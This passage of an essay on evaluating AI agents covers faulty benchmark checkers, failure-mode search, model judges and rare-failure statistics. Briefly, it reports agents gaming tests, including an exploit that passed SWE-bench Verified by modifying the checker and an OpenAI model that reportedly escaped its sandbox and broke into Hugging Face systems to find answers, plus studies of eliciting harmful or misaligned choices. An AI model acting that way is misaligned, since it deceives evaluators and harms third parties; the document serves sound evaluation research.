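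Krentsel and colleagues find both a requirement gap and a model gap in the database example. The requirement gap is that nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the model gap is that real values don't follow the benchmark's formula. But the written requirement was arguably good enough, and the predictable test values were the problem. The sample specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written, and a database that recomputes values breaks that rule as soon as someone stores a value the formula doesn't predict. Liu and colleagues recommend using values containing randomness that the agent can't reconstruct, along with tests that restart the database or put it under memory pressure.

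Whether a trick is a shortcut sometimes depends only on the intended use. On another workload, every key was a whole number from a dense range, so the agent used each key as its own storage position. This would fail for text keys. If the real keys are also dense whole numbers, it is a legitimate optimisation, and Liu and colleagues would write that assumption into the specification.

Some agents attack the test or search for its answers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, without solving any of them. The official checker ran in a container that the agent's patch could modify. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look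 for the reference solutions.

### A checker that overwrote the evidence

A checker can also produce false passes that the agent did nothing to cause. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a case in τ-bench, which compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one a reference solution would produce. To get the reference version, the scoring function resets the database and replays the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version.

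The first score is unaffected, because the function records the agent's final state before the reset. But Chen's own harness scored each conversation again after it ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the function compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye and did nothing passed the database check.

Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls from the 4,320 conversations on a clean database. The conversations themselves could not be regenerated, because the models' provider offers neither fixed seeds nor fixed versions. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of conversations that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883.

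| Agent's model | Success as first recorded | Success after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

The error changed how the agents compared as well as their scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from first place, with a lead too small to be meaningful, to third, clearly behind two of the Qwen models.

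τ-bench's own runner uses the first score, so this error does not affect the results it reports. Its logs are another matter, because the scoring function also appends the reference solution's actions to the record of what the agent did. Chen cites an audit that found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in a public archive. In 58 records the agent had called no tools at all, yet the log showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who searches those logs for failures has to remove actions that the agent never took.

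Chen proposes eight tests for checkers, most of which need few resources. Scoring a run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database in the same state. The order in which runs are scored should not matter. The checker must pass the reference solution and fail any run in which the agent does nothing or says the right words without making the changes. Chen planted defects in three scoring setups, and the tests caught 54 of the 57 that demonstrably changed the checker's behaviour. None of the tests detected that the original checker accepts a required number inside a longer one, so "500" would count as "50". Chen wrote both the tests and the planted defects, so 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown bugs.

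Tools in the test environment can also be faulty. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report that the cancellation tool in τ²-bench's airline domain has only part of its documented effect. The agent has access to this tool in all 50 airline tasks. Their replays changed no verdicts but covered only five of the seven tasks whose reference solution cancels a booking.

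### How ProbeAgent decides whether a test is fair

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, build these precautions into an automated search for failures. Their system starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once and has a language model turn them into new tests. Each test, which they call a probe, has four parts: an environment *E*, an instruction *x*, a checker *g* that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a reference solution π*. ProbeAgent admits a probe only if

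$$g(\pi^*)=1,\qquad g(\text{no action})=0,\qquad \lambda_{\text{read}}=1,\qquad \lambda_{\text{review}}=1$$

The reference solution must pass the check, and doing nothing must fail it. *λ*_read is 1 if the checker's code can be inspected, and *λ*_review is 1 if a reviewer finds no defect. The reviewer is a language model in a separate session that can read the files but not change them. It looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. A rejected probe goes back to the builder, which gets at most five rounds or 30 minutes.

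The rule about inaction removes the weakness behind τ-bench's 38%, but it also makes refusals harder to test. If the passenger has already flown and the right response is to leave RES123 alone, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Such a probe can be admitted only if its checker also requires the agent to do something, such as give the customer an explanation.

Over 1,451 build rounds, running the reference solution and the do-nothing agent eliminated 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the rest. Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Neither run would reveal such a shortcut, because the reference solution does the task properly and the do-nothing agent attempts nothing. In 323 rounds the checker didn't test the requested outcome, in 255 it imposed a requirement that the instruction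 never mentioned, and in 51 the environment revealed the solution.

These counts show how often a strong model writes a test that another session of the same model judges to be bad. Some rejections may be mistaken, and Huang and colleagues report no human audit of them. They did audit a random sample of 20 environments by hand and found problems in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had an ambiguous output format, such as a checker that required spacing the instruction didn't specify. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 15% to 52%. The filter helps, but a failure on a probe that passes it may still come from a flaw in the probe.

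### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

When the agent fails an admitted probe, a model reads the trajectory and proposes an explanation that covers what the agent did wrong or left out, at what stage, what triggered the failure, and what the agent should have done. For example, an agent may add up a total correctly but stop before saving the report it was asked for. The trigger here is the requirement to deliver a file.

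Such an explanation is a guess based on one run. To test it, ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, such as the subject, the data, the tools or the file format. For example, a task to analyze a spreadsheet might become one to query a database and save the result. Each sibling must pass the same admission checks. The same agent then attempts it three times, and a language model checks whether the original error has come back, without counting different errors.

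Let *m* be the number of siblings tested and *ρ* the number in which the error recurs at least once. The verdict is

$$v=\begin{cases}\text{agent behaviour} & m\ge 3,\ \rho/m\ge 2/3\\ \text{weak} & m\ge 3,\ 0<\rho/m<2/3\\ \text{task-specific} & m\ge 3,\ \rho=0\\ \text{unverified} & m<3\end{cases}$$

ProbeAgent produced 239 explanations in this experiment and had the budget to test 119. Of these, 25 had fewer than three siblings and so did not get a full test. Of the 94 that did, 48 (about half) recurred in no sibling, 26 recurred weakly and 20 (about one in five) met the criterion for agent behaviour.

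"Task-specific" is a misleading name for the largest group, because an error can also fail to recur by chance. Suppose an agent makes a certain error with the same probability in every run of every task. With three siblings and three independent runs of each, the verdicts would be distributed as follows.

| Chance of the error in each run | "Agent behaviour" | "Weak" | "Task-specific" |
|---|---|---|---|
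| 2% | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

Agent A, which skips the flown-status check in one run out of 200 whatever the customer writes, would get the verdict "task-specific" about 96% of the time, although its error has nothing to do with the task. Agent B skips the check whenever the customer claims not to have flown. Siblings that keep such a claim, perhaps with a hotel guest who says they never checked in, would probably reveal the failure immediately. But if the explanation attributed the failure to the age of the booking, the siblings would keep the age and drop the claim. Agent B would pass them all, and the developer might dismiss a serious, repeatable failure as a one-off.

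A single failed run is a reason to investigate, but it is rarely enough to identify its cause. The developer can first confirm that the reference solution still passes in the same environment and check the agent's trajectory against the written policy. For τ-bench's airline tasks, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes a failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably served the user, and failed because the answer key conflicts with the policy or with what the tools returned. If the test is sound, repeating the task shows how often the failure occurs there, and running similar tasks shows whether it extends further. Even a failure that never recurs may justify a fix if the agent did something irreversible, such as deleting a customer's data.

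### From single failures to failure modes

A failure mode is an error that recurs across different tasks and can be described in one statement. Outcomes alone don't identify it. If a report file is missing, the agent may never have tried to save it, or it may have tried and failed, and these two errors need different fixes.

ProbeAgent groups failures by cause. It turns the explanation of each failure into a vector, subtracts the average vector so that phrases common to all failures count for less, and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. It links very similar pairs automatically and has a language model judge the doubtful ones. Chains of links can join failures that have little in common, so ProbeAgent also checks each group as a whole. The average similarity inside the group must exceed the similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin. If it doesn't,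 the program cuts the weakest links until the group splits. Without this check, one group contained 650 of 961 failures. A model then writes a description that must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it.

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 configurations, each a combination of a model and a harness, and collected 1,244 failures. These formed 565 groups, 536 of which received a description. In one group, the agent transfers the customer to a human and then skips the closing steps that are still required. In another, it repeatedly plans a tool call but never makes it.

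Most of these groups do not yet show a recurring failure. Of the 565, 361 contain a single failure, and only 27 contain failures from more than one configuration. Sibling tests support the verdict "agent behaviour" for 33 groups, while 404 have no sibling test. The descriptions are good hypotheses to test next, but 536 can't be read as the number of recurring defects. The counts also can't be used to rank agents, because each configuration faced different tests.

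### Models that build, explain and judge

ProbeAgent used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, to write the probes, review them, explain and compare the failures, and describe the groups. It was also the model in some of the agents under test. If it misreads a requirement while writing a probe, it may write a checker and a reference solution that share the misreading, so the solution passes the checker. A second session of the same model may then approve the result. Krentsel and colleagues argue more broadly that reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements can examine the work more closely without learning anything new about what people wanted.

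Huang and colleagues held back a quarter of the failures and had the model match them to descriptions. The same model then graded the matches and marked 88.5% as right, so this accuracy figure partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

In a human check, two annotators each read 30 failures, once with the assigned description and once with a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions fit the failures and are fairly specific. The check didn't test whether the explanations identify the right causes, and nobody reports having checked the recurrence verdicts by hand.

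How far a model can be trusted as a judge depends heavily on the question it has to answer. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge with a detailed rubric agreed with a person on 96% of 941 decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read certain files, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

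Giving judges more information does not necessarily make them more accurate. Advani gave them the full task specification, but the best-performing setup got no better at telling false success from real success on τ²-bench. On AppWorld, another benchmark, judges tended to take a long series of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything.

A judge's verdict also has to reach the people or programs that act on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of test conversations, the automatic release check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a larger set, it flagged none of 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 defects. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The release check did not use those scores and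 failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded rule. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about trouble with the shopping cart or the order confirmation and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The low catch rate therefore reflects the system around the model at least as much as the model's ability to detect problems.

Where possible, a checker should rely on what happened, as VERA's checking programs do, rather than on a model's reading of the conversation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues apply the same principle when they have models write checkers: if the agent's words conflict with the database, the checker goes by the database. They had one model, GLM-5.2, write checkers for τ²-bench in eight harnesses and compared the checkers' verdicts with official verdicts they had already validated. Agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.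 When the checkers erred, they mostly rejected correct solutions, so a developer who uses them should expect many false alarms.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 96% of bad runs and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. If an agent fails in 50 of 10,000 runs, the judge would flag 446 runs, of which 48 are real failures and 398 are false alarms. About nine in ten flags would be wrong, even though the judge is right about 96% of all runs. The developer can estimate the share of false alarms by having people label a random sample of the flagged runs. People also need to label a sample of the runs the judge passed, since those include the failures it missed.

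## How much does a clean test record show?

Suppose an airline runs its agent on 300 requests picked at random from its records, and a reliable checker finds no unchecked cancellation in any run. The agent may still make this mistake. If it did so in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, it would have about a 74% chance of completing all 300 runs without an unchecked cancellation.

A clean record can only rule out high failure rates. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

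$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table shows the upper limit on the failure rate for longer clean records, and the cost of the runs at Claude Opus 4.6's 32 cents per airline task.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Cost |
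|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $96 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $960 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $96,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | $960 million |

A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If all 300 runs pass but the checker misses half of all failures, the limit on the true failure rate is 2%, because the failures it detects occur at half the true rate.

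Higher confidence also requires more runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested language models on school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), and saw no errors in a million samples for some combinations of model and problem. Even then, the 99% confidence interval for the error rate extended to 5.3 errors per million, so a million correct answers were not enough to show that a model was right 99.9999% of the time.

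### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem in aviation long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails once every ten billion hours on average. Waiting for a failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Either test would produce only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

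One proposed shortcut was to fix each bug as it appeared, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the target once its developers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last and so takes longer to find. On the same trend, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

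Another approach was redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on every answer, and each fails once per million inputs, two of them should fail together only about three times in a trillion. This assumes that the programs fail independently, which a test can't confirm because joint failures would be far too rare. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts.

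Developers of agents can easily make the same mistake with monitors. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 conversations and a second model monitoring it misses one violation in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected violation in a million conversations. This calculation assumes that the two models fail independently, but the message that misled the agent may well mislead the monitor too.

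The argument is less discouraging for agents than for aircraft, at least when the target is modest. Butler and Finelli note that testing is feasible for a slow system that can be tested much faster than it runs in use. A company can run thousands of test conversations at once, and an airline might accept one wrongful cancellation in 100,000. But some agents can do far more damage than that. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and tests alone could not show that an agent met a standard like that. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". For a rule as precise as the airline's, gaining confidence from a monitor that blocks unchecked cancellations takes much less work than running three billion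 conversations.

### When 300 runs are worth fewer than 300

The 3/*n* limit assumes that every run uses a new request drawn at random from those customers will send, that runs fail independently, and that the agent stays the same. Ordinary testing violates all three assumptions.

Suppose the 300 runs are ten runs each of 30 requests. If the agent fails at random, like agent A, the repeats are useful. Agent B's failures depend only on the request, so running a request ten times gives no more information than running it once. For an agent like B, the record contains only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

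A clean record is also weaker evidence when the developer has chosen between versions. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A developer who tests up to ten such versions of the agent's instructions, and releases the first with a clean record, has about a 40% chance of finding one to release. Fixing a failure and rerunning the same 300 conversations also weakens the evidence, because the developer has adapted the agent to those conversations. The 3/*n* limit applies again only when the agent is tested on a fresh sample of conversations.

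The limit does not apply to an adaptive search either. If a search that has found many failures in other agents finds none in this one, that is good evidence, probably better than 300 random runs for the kinds of failure it can reach. But no formula turns that evidence into a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find an existing failure.

### Success once and success every time

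An agent's average success rate does not determine how often it will succeed on every attempt at a repeated task. Two agents could each complete 90% of tasks on average. Agent C might have a 90% chance of completing any task, while Agent D always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| | One attempt succeeds | All of eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight attempts succeeds |
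|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Agent D | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column matters to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the solution that works. A customer-service agent gets one attempt with each customer, and a company that receives the same request every day wants it handled correctly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

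$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, which is slightly too high.

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original experiment, completed about 61% of shop tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of completing each task, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. So its failures were concentrated in some tasks, while it completed others reliably. Raising an agent's average success rate to the power *k* can therefore greatly underestimate its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row. But the estimate was close for the travel tasks in Gupta's small benchmark, where it predicts that agents would succeed on both of two attempts 77% of the time, based on their 87.5% success rate on one attempt, and they did so 75% of the time.

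More recent agents are better on both measures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard uses only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. It lists each agent's average success rate *a* and its consistency *C*, the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over tasks. Expanding the square gives *a* + (*C* − 1)/4 for the average of *p̂*², which is roughly the chance of succeeding twice on the same task. The last column below includes a small correction that assumes five runs per task, as in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues.

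| Success on one attempt | Consistency | Estimated success on both of two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 63% |

The first and third agents are less than five points apart on one attempt but 13 points apart on two. With only 26 tasks, these numbers are uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues find that over two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

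Disagreement between runs can also be a sign that an agent may fail a task, even before anyone has checked the answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found in 8,000 runs that all four models tested sometimes took different actions on identical inputs, and that they were more often correct on tasks where they acted consistently. This is partly because easy tasks produce both consistent actions and correct answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that six models usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Only differences in the choice and order of tools predicted failure. A developer could use disagreement to pick tasks for closer review, but would miss consistent mistakes like agent B's.

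### Forecasting failures rarer than the test can reach

Running each request many times also lets testers estimate risks at a larger scale than the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's response to one fixed query shows a given behaviour. A query can pass a single test and still have an elicitation probability of 2%.

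A model that refuses a harmful request once will often answer it if asked enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them within 10,000 tries.

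In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability shows roughly what a one-in-1,000 query looks like. A deployment with 100,000 queries will probably contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues estimate how much worse from the rate at which the highest probabilities rise within the test. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score is about −1.93 when *p* is 0.001 and −1.53 when *p* is 0.01, and it keeps rising as *p* approaches 1. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, allows three basic shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line at high scores:

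$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. If *Q* is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=aQ+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The paper prints this last step with the opposite sign on *b*. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose the top one-in-100 request to the airline agent leads to an unchecked cancellation with probability 0.001, and the top one-in-1,000 request with probability 0.01. A line through these two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −15.58. On this line, every tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *p* by 1.5.

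| Request | −log *p* | Chance of an unchecked cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

With the sign as printed, the forecast for one in 10,000 would be 0.99 instead of 0.046.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each query was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them produce a particular harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability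 among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. So a single forecast can be badly wrong even though the method is usually close.

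Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting through tools over many steps, and Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended prompts.

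Applying the method to agents would be harder. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model, without sampling. The probability that an agent skips a check somewhere in a long conversation has to be estimated by running the agent repeatedly. When Jones and colleagues used sampling, they took 100 responses per query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour. If no run of a request fails, the estimated probability is zero and the score is undefined, so an airline with a completely clean record would have no scores to fit.

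The straight-line forecast also depends on the worst queries in the test resembling milder versions of the worst ones in use. This isn't true for Agent B, because a test with no customers who say they didn't fly shows no sign of its failure. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their largest forecasts covered just under three orders of magnitude. They think the method would extend to billions of queries but haven't tested it.

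The distribution matters even more because small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 0.15%. They also accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, but they had split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions at random between the test and deployment sets. Nearly every "unseen" query was a new wording of a question already in the test, and forecasting the risk of those is much easier than forecasting the risk of new kinds of request.

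### Testing risky cases more often

If the airline already suspects that certain requests cause trouble, it can test them more often than customers send them and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 0.5% of customers claim, unprompted, that they haven't flown. The airline runs 200 test conversations, half of them with the claim. This agent, which is less extreme than agent B, fails in 20 of the 100 conversations with the claim and in none of the others.

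The raw failure rate of 10% is far too high, because the test contains 100 times as many claims as real traffic does. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each failure:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that a customer sends case *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the test includes it. A conversation with the claim has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.01/200, or 0.1%. This is called stratified sampling because the tester fixed the number of runs in each group beforehand. With purely random tests, the airline would have needed about 1,000 conversations on average to see one of these failures.

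The 0.1% estimate is much less certain than it looks. The 100 ordinary conversations were clean, but by the 3/*n* rule this only puts an upper limit of about 3% on their failure rate. They represent 99.5% of real traffic, so the overall rate could also be about 3%, thirty times the estimate. If all 200 conversations had been random and clean, the limit would have been 1.5%. Oversampling gives the airline a good measurement of the risk it already knew about, but weaker evidence about everything else.

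The method works best when nearly all failures come from a small group of inputs. Kim and colleagues found this was true of their maths problems. They took templates from a standard collection and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. For one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

A tester doesn't need to know about such a pattern in advance. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which starts with random problems, finds the values that appear most often among the failures, and makes those values more likely in the next round. They repeated this ten times and reweighted the results as above. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, random testing needed 156 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate.

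That figure applies when the model's answer is a majority vote over 16 attempts. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. With a vote over four attempts, the saving on the same template fell to 1.06 times, or almost nothing. Most savings across the experiments were well below twenty times, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective without voting. An agent usually handles each customer's request once, so the smaller savings are probably a better guide for its developers.

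The estimate is unbiased only if the test has some chance of including every case that can fail. A common safeguard, which Kim and colleagues also used, is to keep drawing part of the sample from the original distribution. This gives every case some chance of being included, but a finite test can still miss some. Suppose one request in 1,000 is in Spanish and makes the agent fail, but the search hasn't found this and adds no Spanish requests. If a tenth of the sample is random, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of including no Spanish requests. With 1,000 purely random runs, the chance would be 37%. The guided test is therefore more likely to miss the problem, and its confidence interval may be misleadingly narrow.

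The same reweighting can be applied to a model's responses instead of its inputs. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a version of each model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It would reduce the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies without tools.

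*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only a model's replies. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long answer, it sends the model random prompts, keeps those with answers above a length cutoff, and creates variations of them whose answers also meet the cutoff. It then repeats this with a higher cutoff. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the final set exceeds the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method estimated such probabilities for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

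This depends on a measure that rises gradually towards failure. Length does, but an unchecked cancellation has no such measure, which is also a problem for adaptive stress testing. The program also generates its prompts from random numbers, and the resulting strings of words are unlike what customers write. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their probabilities for comparing models under identical conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

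## How realistic must the test conditions be?

After 300 clean runs, the airline can conclude that its agent's failure rate is below about 1% only if the agent would have behaved the same way with real customers. Most tests differ from real use in at least one of three ways: a language model plays the customer, software imitates the tools, or something in the conversation reveals that it is a test. Each difference can push the measured failure rate up or down. Running more of the same tests doesn't remove this bias, because every run shares it.

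### Simulated customers

A tester gives a simulated user instructions, such as "you want to cancel RES123 and get a refund", and has the simulated user talk to the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave people the same kind of instructions. They recruited 451 participants online to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks, then had 31 language models play the same parts. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the checker stayed the same.

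The agent failed 36.4% of the tasks with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated people, and its failure rate with the most favourable one was 22.2%. A developer who relied on that simulator would have underestimated the failure rate by about two fifths.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give all their details at the start, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing. They also complained less when something went wrong. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a common choice of simulator.

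| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. Four of the models had been fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human, and the agent completed fewer tasks with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the instruction sheet. One of them, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

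Better models and better prompts don't reliably make simulated users behave like human ones. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Telling GPT-5-mini how people behave made some of its behavior more human but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

A simulator can also come close to the average success rate with real people while making larger errors in both directions on particular groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the agent five times on each of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o also simulating the customer. They picked three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five, which made 18 tasks with an average success rate of 50%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer.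 With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time overall, but 30.8% on the tasks it had never completed with the simulator and 39.0% on those it had completed in three runs out of five.

The first of these differences is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the bottom group would have gone better on a second try even with the same simulator. How the tasks were chosen doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, and chance alone should have moved that group up slightly. However, each group contained only three tasks.

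The choice of customer simulator affects the measured success rate too. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changes the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

A single simulator also can't show which customers the agent serves badly. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

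Participants who play customers also differ from real customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user in 62.2% of the first group and 40% of the second. A participant who forgets an item on the instruction sheet fails the task, but real customers have no such sheet. Some of the gap between people and simulators therefore probably comes from the role-play, and the size of the gap in real use is uncertain. The checker adds more uncertainty. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, although a customer can't see whether the right record changed.

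Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the developer tests widely with simulators, then has people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

### Simulated tools

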